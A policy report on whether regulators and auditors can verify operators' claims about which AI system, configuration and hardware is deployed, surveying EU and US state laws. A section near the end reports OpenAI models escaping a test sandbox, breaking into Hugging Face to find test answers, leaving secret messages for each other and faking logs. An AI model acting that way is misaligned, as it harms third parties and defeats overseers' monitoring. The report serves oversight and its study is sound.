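# Operators' Own Reports about Deployed AI Systems, and What Independent Verification Would Require

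## What does an operator claim when it says which AI system is running?

Most large AI models run as hosted services, meaning that a company keeps the model on its own computers and answers requests that customers send over the internet. The company running the service is its operator, whether or not it built the model. A deployment claim is an operator's statement about which model it is running, how it has set the model up or what hardware it uses. Operators make these claims in product documentation, safety reports, contracts and regulatory filings. Customers and officials mostly see only the service's inputs and outputs, so they have little evidence for checking the claims.

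An operator's claim about which AI system it is running can be true or false regardless of whether that system is safe. But a regulator can learn about the public's risk from a safety test only if the public is using the system that the testers examined.

### From a request to an answer

A customer's software sends text to the operator along with an identifier, which is the public name or version string of the requested model. Some identifiers are aliases, which the operator can point at a different model at any time. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* for July 2026, requests for "gpt-5.6" go to a model whose full name is "gpt-5.6-sol". *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), a survey of nine model developers and seven hosting services, found that DeepSeek had kept the alias "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months.

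Model substitution means serving a different model from the one named, and Anthropic and OpenAI both disclose cases where their filters trigger it. Anthropic runs automated checks on every request to Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, and on the files and search results those models read. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, a request for help writing a software exploit may go to the older Opus 4.8 instead, with a notice to the user and a label on the answer. OpenAI sends suspicious traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, to the less capable GPT-5.2 and shows the switch in the customer's request logs, according to its *Cyber Safety*.

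A filter can also change the answer while the model stays the same. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it included a safeguard that weakened the model's help with cutting-edge AI development without notifying the user. Anthropic disclosed this in one paragraph of the 319-page system card, its safety report on the model. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the company expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic. At that rate, a user who sent a thousand ordinary requests would probably never have encountered it. Goldman also reported that, within about a day of the release, Anthropic agreed to make the safeguard visible after an outcry from researchers.

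The operator's software then adds its own text to the customer's. This includes the system prompt (standing instructions that customers usually don't see), any documents the software has looked up, and descriptions of tools the model may use. Small changes to this added text can affect the output. On 16 April 2026 Anthropic told the models in Claude Code, its programming tool, to be less wordy. Together with other prompt changes, this instruction made the models' code worse, and Anthropic withdrew it four days later. The template for Meta's Llama 3.2 writes the current date into the system prompt, and Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, found that this alone could change the output on up to 37.6% of prompts when a series of tests ran over two calendar days.

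The computer then uses the weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model, to work out a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Operators often quantize the weights, which means storing them at lower numerical precision to save memory, and this can alter the model's behaviour. Abraham and Bucknall found that the hosting company Together AI publishes the precision at which it serves OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, while Groq, which hosts the same weights, does not.

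Serving software picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It can also adjust the probabilities before it picks. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026) analyzes the effect of such adjustments. Suppose the weights give the next token $w$ the probability $P(w)$. If the software adds a score $s(w)$ with strength $\lambda$, the probability of $w$ becomes proportional to $P(w)e^{\lambda s(w)}$. For any other distribution $Q$ that gives zero probability to the tokens $P$ rules out, setting $s(w) = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{Q(w)}{P(w)}$ turns $P$ into exactly $Q$. A different model with no adjustment could also produce $Q$, so an outsider who sees only the answers cannot tell whether the operator changed the weights or the software around them.

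This is a proof about what is possible. Software that imitated another model token for token would need that model's probabilities at every step, so in practice it would have to run that model. But a hidden prompt or a retrieved document easily creates the same kind of ambiguity.

Last, the chips a system runs on also affect its text. Cooper and colleagues ran three small open models on three types of NVIDIA processor, with identical weights, prompts and software, and with random sampling turned off so that the software always took the most probable token. Depending on the model and the test, between 31% and 100% of problems produced different text on at least one pair of processors. Computers round after every addition, so $(a+b)+c$ can differ slightly from $a+(b+c)$, and different processors add in different orders. When two candidate tokens are nearly tied, the rounding determines which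 one is chosen, and all the text after it can differ. Cooper and colleagues eliminated nearly all of these differences by fixing the order of most of the additions.

The configuration is everything besides the weights that shapes the system's behaviour: the system prompt, filters, tools, routing, sampling settings and serving software. An operator can change the weights, the chips or any part of the configuration without changing the public name.

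### Five claims in one sentence

Suppose an operator gives a regulator the following statement, which is invented:

> The 1 March version of model M, with filter F, runs on 10,000 chips at site S, and no other model of this class is in use.

It contains five claims, and any one of them could be false while the other four are true.

| Words | Kind of claim | What the words leave open |
|---|---|---|
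| "Model M, version of 1 March" | Identity of the model | Which exact weights, and at what precision |
| "with filter F" | Configuration | System prompt, tools, routing and sampling; whether F checks every request |
| "on 10,000 chips at site S" | Hardware | The type of chip; whether M also runs elsewhere |
| "runs" | Continuity over time | From when, and until when |
| "no other model of this class is in use" | Completeness | What belongs to the class; whether use inside the company counts |

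Operators are often vague about which AI system is running. Abraham and Bucknall give the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, whose system card reports safety scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Customers can request a dated version, "gpt-5-2025-08-07", but nothing in the card connects these names. Seven of the nine developers in the survey publish safety measurements, but only Anthropic names the exact version it tested, and some of its figures are the highest scores from several internal versions, including ones without safeguards. None of the nine gives outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering them is the model in the report. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, a developer should specify which tested versions were identical to the deployed one, or make clear that none was. This would make the naming clear, but readers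 would still have to take the developer's word that the versions match.

Two services can sell the same model with different configurations. Microsoft's Azure applies content filtering by default to OpenAI's GPT-5 models, but OpenAI's own service doesn't apply that filtering. The claim "GPT-5 is running" would be true of both.

An operator's claims about hardware can cover its type, number and location, and customers already pay for guarantees about location. According to Anthropic's *Data residency*, Anthropic charges 1.1 times the standard rate to process requests only in the United States. The customer's evidence that this happened is a field in the response that Anthropic fills in.

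Operators' claims that a model will stay the same need close reading. Anthropic promises in *Model IDs and versioning* not to update "the weights or configuration" behind an existing model ID. The same document says that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change, and occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. Both statements can be true only if "configuration" means something narrower than most readers would assume. OpenAI offers snapshots, which it describes as a way to lock in a specific version. The only snapshot listed in its *GPT-6 Astra* is "gpt-6-astra", so a customer cannot tell from the name whether it is a fixed version or an alias.

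An inspector can check the other four claims by examining M and the machines it runs on, but that can't establish completeness, the claim that there isn't also a model N. For that, the inspector has to account for everything else the operator's chips could have been doing, including internal deployment, the use of a model only inside the company that built it. Whether a completeness claim is true also depends on which services it covers. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock platform listed the model until 10 September. During those 143 days, the statement "Claude 3 Haiku is no longer in use" would have been true of Anthropic's service but false of Bedrock.

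### Pinning a claim to a system

Hashes are a good solution to the naming problem for ordinary software. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single character of the file changes the code, and with a sound method nobody can practically construct a second file with the same code. Two people can therefore compare hashes to know whether they have the same program.

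*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) describes how programmers have built on this. Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, identifies each saved version by a hash of its contents. Git also has named pointers to versions. Branches move as the code develops, while tags are supposed to stay in place, though people can move them. For important purposes, programmers record the hash. Some projects also make their builds reproducible, so that the same source code always yields the same program bit for bit. An outsider can then build the program from the published source and check that its hash matches that of the distributed copy.

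A hosted AI system is hard to identify this way because the customer never holds the file. A hash of the weights would also leave out the router, the filters and the prompt, which the software combines anew for each request. One partial solution comes from Replicate, a hosting company that identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available. Abraham and Bucknall rate this as the strongest link of its kind in their survey. A tester can use the hash to record exactly which system she meant. She still has to trust that Replicate loaded that system onto the machine that answers her, unless the hardware can sign a statement of what it loaded, which is the idea behind attestation.

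Ristea and Mavroudis define the difference formally. A *resolution* $r$ takes an identifier $i$ and returns the exact system it refers to, or the symbol $\bot$ if nobody can recover one. A *context* $C$ is where people will rely on a claim, defined by a period of time, a country, a group of users, or some combination. The resolution is *stable* for $i$ over $C$ if $r(i;c)$ is the same system for every observation $c$ in $C$. A claim about the system is *bound* if $r$ is stable for $i$ over the context of use and $r(i) \neq \bot$, and *unbound* otherwise.

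Suppose an auditor tests M on 3 March and finds that it refuses a certain class of harmful request. On 10 March the operator replaces filter F but keeps the name. The auditor's finding is still true of the system she tested, but the name no longer refers to that system, so anyone relying on the finding in April can't assume it applies to the system now running under that name. If a second team then repeats the test and gets a different result, it can't tell whether the first result was wrong, its own method differs, or the system has changed.

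Ristea and Mavroudis count hardware and serving software as part of the system, and they treat a name as unstable when it leads to "materially different" systems, but they don't say how large a difference is material. On a strict reading, the rounding differences that Cooper and colleagues measured would be enough to unbind a claim whenever a request ran on another type of chip, and almost no claim about a large service would hold. When Ristea and Mavroudis studied the version markers that OpenAI attaches to its answers, they found no model name that stayed with one marker. So a useful deployment claim has to state which layers the operator will hold fixed, and how much variation in the rest the parties will accept.

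### Error, drift and deception

An operator can be wrong about its own system. On 5 August 2025 Anthropic mistakenly began sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. The error affected 0.8% of requests at first, but a routine change in how the company spread its traffic made it worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. Anthropic admits in *A postmortem of three recent issues* that its evaluations didn't capture the decline users were reporting. Another of the bugs came from the compiler for Google's TPUs, one of the three families of chips on which Anthropic serves Claude. An executive who signed a statement about Sonnet 4's configuration that August could have done so in good faith. Measuring the running machines exposes such errors, whereas design documents describe only what the engineers intended. An operator that is honestly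 mistaken has good reason to help with those measurements.

A statement that was true when the operator made it can also become false through configuration drift, in which a running system changes while its name stays the same. Ristea and Mavroudis stress that drift need not involve deception or negligence, since operators repair faults, tighten filters and try out new versions on some of their users. The claim "with filter F" may be right on the day of filing and wrong six weeks later. Even a thorough inspection doesn't help much if it happens only once, so the regulator needs recurring checks and a dated record of changes. Even the operator may struggle to work out afterwards what happened. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic made several changes to Claude Code, each affecting a different part of the traffic on a different schedule. At first, neither its staff's use of the tool nor its evaluations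 reproduced the problems that users reported.

When an operator knowingly makes a false statement, the regulator also has to doubt its logs and change records. Ristea and Mavroudis consider an operator that alters its system and then tunes the new version to answer the expected test questions as the old one did. Even a tester with unlimited questions could miss the change if the operator can predict them. The operator in the invented statement could more easily run a second model on undeclared chips at another site, and every record about M would remain accurate. To catch that, the regulator needs evidence that the operator cannot produce or edit alone.

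Whether an outdated statement is drift or deception depends on what the operator knows. If its engineers replace filter F in April and nobody tells the staff who deal with the regulator, the March statement is merely out of date. Once those staff find out and leave it uncorrected, they are misleading the regulator, even though the running system is the same as it was before they found out.

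## What must operators report by law, and what can regulators check for themselves?

If the operator in the invented statement replaces filter F in April, whether it has to tell a regulator depends on where it does business and, in most places, on whether it thinks the change is important. As of December 2026, four laws set the main reporting duties for the largest AI developers: the European Union's AI Act and state laws in California, New York and Illinois. The United States had no comprehensive federal AI law when the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported on California's rules in September 2026.

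The three state laws share most of their wording. They cover frontier models, which are broadly capable models trained with more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations. Most duties fall on large frontier developers, which are companies that train such models and, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. None of the three laws covers a company that only hosts other companies' models, though its customers depend just as much on what it says about how it deploys them.

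The AI Act has one set of rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks, and another for AI systems with sensitive uses. The table compares the rules for general-purpose models with the state laws.

| | EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois AI Safety Measures Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | Disclosure statement January 2027, safety framework and audit January 2028 |
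| What the developer reports | Technical documents on request; for the riskiest models, serious incidents and (under a voluntary code) a detailed report on each model | Safety framework; a report on each new model; incidents within 15 days; quarterly summaries of risks from internal use | As in California, but incidents within 72 hours; also a disclosure statement every two years | As in New York, but a disclosure statement every year; also a yearly audit report |
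| Who receives it | The EU's AI Office | The public; the Office of Emergency Services | The public; an office in the Department of Financial Services | The public; the state emergency management agency; the attorney general |
| Change that calls for a new report | A material change in capabilities, as the developer judges it | A substantial modification, by the developer's own criteria | As in California | As in California |
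| Power to examine the running system | Yes | None in the act | None in the act | None in the act |
| Outside audit | No | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Highest penalty for a false statement | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

### The European Union

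High-risk systems under the AI Act include those used in areas such as hiring, credit and policing, and those built into regulated products such as medical devices. For most systems in the first group, the provider (the company that puts the system on the market) assesses its own compliance and signs a declaration of conformity. Outside bodies examine some biometric systems, as well as products that already needed outside approval under other safety laws.

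The declaration must give the system's name and type, and any further reference officials need to identify and trace it. As written, this comes close to requiring a bound claim. But a version string would presumably satisfy the rule, and that could leave the claim unbound.

The provider has to repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. A provider whose original assessment allowed for filter updates could probably replace filter F without repeating the assessment.

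These high-risk duties don't apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It moved the start date for the sensitive uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Guidance from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, gives the same new date. Systems built into regulated products have until August 2028.

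The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Article 53 requires developers to keep technical documentation, but they have to hand it over only if the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, asks for it. Article 55 also requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to test them, reduce the risks they find, secure the models and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations falls into this category.

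Developers can show that they meet these duties by signing a voluntary Code of Practice. As *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes the Code, a signatory gives the AI Office a detailed Model Report when it puts a model on the market, and updates the report when the model's capabilities change materially. The Code's examples of such changes include "access to additional tools" and more computing power used for each answer. So a developer may have to file an update even if it changes only the configuration, not the weights. But it must reassess only when it has reasonable grounds to believe that the change has "materially undermined" its earlier safety case, and the developer itself makes that judgment.

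Of the four jurisdictions, only the EU has an AI law that lets officials examine a model themselves. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the developer's documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance. If that information isn't enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, the Commission can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so under Article 92. It can demand access through the model's API (the connection that customers' software uses) or by other technical means, including source code.

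These powers exist to check compliance and risk, and it is less clear how well they would work for checking a deployment claim. An evaluator who connects through an API examines whatever the operator sends back, so she would still need a way to confirm that the public is getting the same system. Source code would help her examine the filters and the router, but she would have to confirm that it is the code that is running.

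Articles 91 and 92 have applied only since 2 August 2026. The political agreement on the Omnibus did not change that date, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance publisher. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the final amendment expanded the AI Office's enforcement role. It is unclear whether the AI Office has tested any model under Article 92, and any such test would be at most four months old. The frontier laws in the three American states give officials no power to test models.

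A developer of a general-purpose model that gives the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to an Article 91 request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing access under Article 92 carries the same maximum. For high-risk systems, the maximum for misleading national authorities is 1% of turnover or €7.5 million. The 3% fine covers negligent errors as well as deliberate ones, so an operator can still be fined for a statement it believed.

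### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. Under the text of the law, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the report must include the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, languages, types of output and intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. New York and Illinois adopted the same list.

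Nothing on the list identifies the weights, the precision at which the operator serves them, the system prompt or the chips. The release date comes closest to identifying a version. An operator could therefore comply with all three laws without making most of the claims in the invented statement about model M. If its transparency report describes tests on one version while the public uses another, the laws don't require any identifier that officials could use to compare the two.

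A developer must also publish a report when it releases a "substantially modified" version of an existing model. None of the three laws defines the phrase. Instead, each large developer describes in its published safety framework how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report. If its framework treats filter changes as routine maintenance, the developer can replace filter F in April without publishing a report in any of the three states.

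Bans on false statements may apply once an operator makes a statement, but they are narrow. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading claims about how much catastrophic risk their models pose or how they manage it. It also bars a large developer from misstating whether it follows its own framework. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, for example by helping someone make weapons or by escaping control.

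If the operator's framework relies on filter F to block help with biological weapons, then falsely claiming in the invented statement that F is running could well violate the ban. Falsely claiming that the chips are at site S probably wouldn't, unless the location mattered to one of the framework's safeguards.

The ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. This would probably protect an executive who didn't know about a routing bug like Anthropic's in August 2025. The state would also have to find out what the company knew. Only the attorney general can sue, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. For a developer with annual revenue of $500 million, the smallest that counts as large, this is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The EU maximum would be €15 million for a company of that size and €300 million for one with €10 billion in annual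 revenue.

The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk covers every frontier developer, but the penalty clause applies only to large ones. New York and Illinois copied both provisions.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and signed the amendment in March 2026, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, closely follows California's SB 53 but sends reports to a new office within New York's financial regulator. Unlike SB 53, it will require large developers, from January 2027, to file a disclosure statement before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state.

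That statement must give the developer's names, addresses, main owners and contact people, but it doesn't have to list the developer's models. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially, and failing to correct false information can cost $1,000 a day, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*.

New York's office could ask for much more without a new law. The disclosure statement must contain "all the information required by the office", and Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* also lets the office make rules and consider further reporting requirements. The office could fairly argue that these provisions let it require a list of the frontier models each developer runs, with a hash of each model's weights. A developer might challenge such a rule as going beyond the purpose of the act. Even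 if the rule survived, the office would only have a better statement from the developer, because the act doesn't let it inspect the machines.

Illinois went further when its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois was the third state to pass such a law and the first to require outside audits of frontier developers. New York City already required outside bias audits of hiring algorithms. From 2028, each large developer in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result.

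The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* entitles the auditor to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of what the developer published. The developer can require her to read these materials on its premises and restrict her from taking notes or making copies. Her report must state whether the developer substantially complied, describe any material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls, and explain her method and the kinds of information she examined.

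Whether the yearly audit would uncover a false deployment claim depends on how auditors interpret their task. The audit covers compliance with the section of the act that contains the framework, the transparency reports and the ban on false statements. An auditor could reasonably conclude that she can't certify a framework that relies on filter F without testing whether F is running. But the act gives her access to "materials", which might mean only documents, and it doesn't mention live systems, server logs or weights. A cautious developer could hand over its design documents and change records and argue that these were enough. The audit doesn't cover incident reporting, which is in a different section.

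State officials receive the auditor's conclusions but see less of the evidence than the auditor does. Within 30 days, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report, and sends the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. If they ask for the full report, the developer may still redact it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and it chooses what to remove on those grounds. It must describe and justify each kind of redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward.

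### Models that stay inside the company

Developers have to publish a transparency report only when they deploy a model. All three states define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a developer can use a new model internally for months before it has to publish anything about it. Kwon and Casper examined how the rules handle internal deployment in the EU, California, New York and a proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. They argue that internal systems deserve at least as much attention as public ones, because companies often run them with fewer safeguards and give them access to private code and the ability to start training runs.

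Kwon and Casper found three gaps, one of which is unclear scope. California and New York require a large developer's framework to cover the decision to use a model "extensively internally", but neither state defines "extensively". It could refer to the number of users, the hours of use or how far the company relies on the results. The EU rules are unclear for a different reason. The EU AI Act covers AI systems that a company puts into service for its "own use", which seems to include internal deployment, and exempts systems built solely for scientific research. But its rules for general-purpose models refer to placing a model "on the market". Kwon and Casper address this by citing one of the Act's recitals (the explanatory notes before its articles), which treats a model as on the market once its developer builds it into a system that is in service.

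That argument is plausible, but it does not fit easily with another of Kwon and Casper's findings. They report that for internal-only models, the AI Office receives mainly a high-level description of the developer's safety processes, because the Code requires the detailed Model Report only when a developer places a model on the market. If building a model into an internal system counts as placing it on the market, the developer should have to submit the Model Report as well. Kwon and Casper acknowledge that key boundaries in the Act are untested, and a developer and the AI Office could easily disagree about this one.

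The second gap is that the rules require assessments at fixed moments, while internal systems change continuously. In Kwon and Casper's example, a company assesses a model in January, then fine-tunes it (trains it further) every day in February and connects it to new tools. By March the model may be able to do much more than it could in January. If the company treats each daily change as immaterial, it never has to report their combined effect. Customers who build software on a public model complain when it changes, which gives the operator a reason to keep versions stable, but an internal model has no such customers.

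California and New York require developers to send officials a summary every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the requirement does not set how often developers must carry out such assessments. In California, a developer can replace the quarterly schedule with "another reasonable schedule" of its own by telling the state in writing, whereas New York's office has to agree to a different schedule. Kwon and Casper point out that officials receive neither the underlying test data nor the incident logs, and that neither law gives them a way to check the summary against what the company is running.

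The third gap is that regulators can often demand details about a system, but only once they know it exists. The clearest example is the proposed federal law, which would let the Department of Energy request code, training data and weights from developers, but would ban non-compliant deployment only when a system leaves the developer's custody. A company could keep a powerful system to itself for years, in breach of its duty to cooperate, and Kwon and Casper see no way for the department to find out unless an employee reports it or the company releases the system.

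The circularity is less severe for well-known companies. The AI Office knows that OpenAI and Anthropic exist, and it could ask either of them under Article 91 to list the general-purpose models it uses internally, provided those models fall under the Act. The harder problem is checking that the list is complete. A false answer would expose the company to a large fine, but the AI Office would need some independent evidence of the missing model before it could impose the fine. New York's disclosure statements have the same limitation, since officials will learn from them which companies to ask but not what those companies run.

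Kwon and Casper published their analysis in January 2026, and later laws change only parts of it. Illinois's law repeats the phrase "use it extensively internally" and again leaves it undefined. It partly addresses their complaint that the state laws contain no independent verification, because the section it requires to be audited includes the summaries of risk from internal use. Illinois and California protect employees who report violations, but New York's act doesn't. In the EU, the Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems, so a company that uses one only internally, for example to screen job applicants, has until December 2027 to comply.

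### The breach that SB 53 did not cover

In July 2026 the AI company Hugging Face disclosed that an automated attacker had broken into its systems and carried out more than 17,000 actions within hours. OpenAI then announced that the attacker was its own software. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off, in an environment that was supposed to have no route to the open internet. The models, which included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, found a flaw in the one service that connected the environment to the outside. They moved through OpenAI's research network to a machine with internet access, then broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

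SB 53 had been in force for six months but did not require OpenAI to report any of this. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services testified that the incident "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Two of them, unauthorised access to weights and loss of control of a model, count only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. A third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, such as a cyberattack that a model carries out without human oversight, with a threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. An incident in which a model escapes its developer's control and breaks into another company without injuring anyone falls under none of these.

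The fourth kind of incident is harder to dismiss. It covers a model that uses deception against its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, and it requires no injury. The law excludes safety evaluations only from this fourth kind, and only when the evaluation was "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning the deception. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. KQED described the exclusion more broadly, reporting that the law expressly excludes the sort of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Mission Local, citing an investigation by the research group METR, reported that the agents left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs.

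So the incident was arguably reportable, but only if the deception met a further condition, that it "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", which the law doesn't explain. The developer is the first to judge whether an incident meets that condition, and if it decides not to report, the state may never learn of the incident. Officials could consider the question in this case because Hugging Face and OpenAI had both gone public. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

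OpenAI also set the terms on which the public learned about the incident. It let outside researchers investigate but limited them to an 18-day period starting on 26 June, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The researchers agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how it had responded. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since announced an investigation. SB 53 gives him no right to inspect OpenAI's systems, though he may have broader powers under other state laws.

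New York and Illinois use the same four definitions, so the same breach would probably go unreported there. Illinois's governor signed the state's version of the law ten days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. New York's office can add reporting requirements, so it might be able to require reports of such breaches.

*OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information. That wording would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but the state would still depend on the developer to notice such an attack and recognise its own model as the source. In July, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI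 linked the attack to its own test.

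## Why do regulators and auditors accept the operator's word?

A regulator who received the invented statement about model M would probably have to take it on trust, even if the law let her question it. The operator holds nearly all the evidence, and few public agencies have the skills to examine it. Auditors have more access to the running system, but usually under contracts that the operator helped to write.

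### Facts that only the operator has

Apart from a model's answers, outsiders have only the documents that its operator publishes. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury (2026) examined 61 claims from 16 publications by 12 model creators, using a six-part scoring scheme to judge whether someone could check each claim with only the information released alongside it. Just 21% of the claims, or about 13, passed. The rest failed mainly because the wording was ambiguous, the description of the test was incomplete, or outsiders had no access to the setting in which the developer ran the test.

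A claim that fails Chaudhury's test may still be true. The sample was also small. Even if Chaudhury had picked the 61 claims at random, the true share of checkable claims could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 33%. In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule rated 412 claims from model cards (fact sheets that developers publish with their models) and from the reports of HELM, a Stanford project that runs standard tests on models. Mahule judged 38.1% of all claims well supported, but only 26.3% of those about safety. The two studies used different scales, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but in both, most claims fell short.

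Both studies looked mainly at claims about model performance and safety. Claims about deployment would probably do worse, because an outsider with enough information can repeat a test but not the loading of weights onto someone else's server.

### Secrets, real and convenient

Operators have good reasons not to open their systems to everyone. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without paying for its training, and someone who knew exactly how a filter worked could evade it more easily. Service logs also contain customers' conversations. Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) observe in *Don't Trust the Process* that companies commonly cite trade secrets, privacy and security when they limit access, and that the lack of access makes it easier for them to misrepresent their systems.

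SB 53 extends this secrecy to some of what California receives. Under the text in AGORA, the Office of Emergency Services must allow only staff with a specific need to see companies' summaries of risk from internal use, and the state's public records law doesn't apply to those summaries. Academics therefore can't check them against the companies' other statements.

Other industries let outsiders check confidential facts. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that companies routinely show sensitive information to financial auditors, prospective buyers and the security firms they hire to attack their networks. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a recent example in AI, in which AVERI, the auditing organisation where Brundage works, audited Google DeepMind inside a secure enclave, a controlled environment for examining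 material that the company won't hand over. One audit with a willing company is thin evidence, but it suggests that outsiders can check an AI company's confidential information, though at greater expense.

Governments also accept self-reports from their own agencies, where trade secrets can hardly be the obstacle. CalMatters' *State claims there's zero high-risk AI in California government* (2025) reported that about 200 California agencies had told the state they used no automation for sensitive decisions, despite ample evidence that some did. New York City relies on its agencies to report their own AI tools, according to a state audit that City & State New York (2026) covered in August 2026. Asking agencies takes little effort and gives officials an answer they can put on file.

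### Agencies that cannot keep up

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal that would require CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, to evaluate frontier models before release. CAISI couldn't block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute concludes that the requirement would be effective only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every release, even though the institute counts only about five frontier developers.

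Regulators also recruit from a small pool. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report on how to implement SB 53, has 13 authors. By the time it appeared, one had moved to California's Office of Emergency Services and another to Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers had gone to OpenAI.

New York City's law on hiring software offers a rare measurement of how well an agency checks what companies publish. Local Law 144 requires an employer that screens candidates with an automated tool to hire an independent auditor every year to compare how the tool treats people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, largely by responding to complaints.

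In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of the department's previous two years of work. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had reviewed 32 of the posted bias audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of the calls did not reach the department. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the department's documentation was incomplete.

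The 17 problems are only potential violations. But both teams read the same public documents, so secrecy can't explain the difference in their findings. A shortage of expertise doesn't fully explain it either, because the department had its own enforcement workbook and access to the city's technology office, and used neither. It has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviewing employers and having them demonstrate their tools where appropriate. Before that, an employer could presumably have passed the department's review by posting a flawless audit of a tool it no longer used.

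Inspecting the running system would help, but AI systems change faster than inspectors can visit. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. The instruction that made Anthropic's Claude Code write worse code in April 2026 was in place for four days. An inspector visiting on one random day a year would have had about a 1% chance (4/365) of seeing it, and one visiting every quarter would have had about a 4% chance.

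### Auditors who work on the company's terms

Auditors should be in a better position than officials, because a company can give them access to far more than it publishes. But according to Brundage and colleagues, developers usually grant this access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. The developer can influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessors publish. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI used this influence to exclude its own safeguards and response from the outside researchers' remit.

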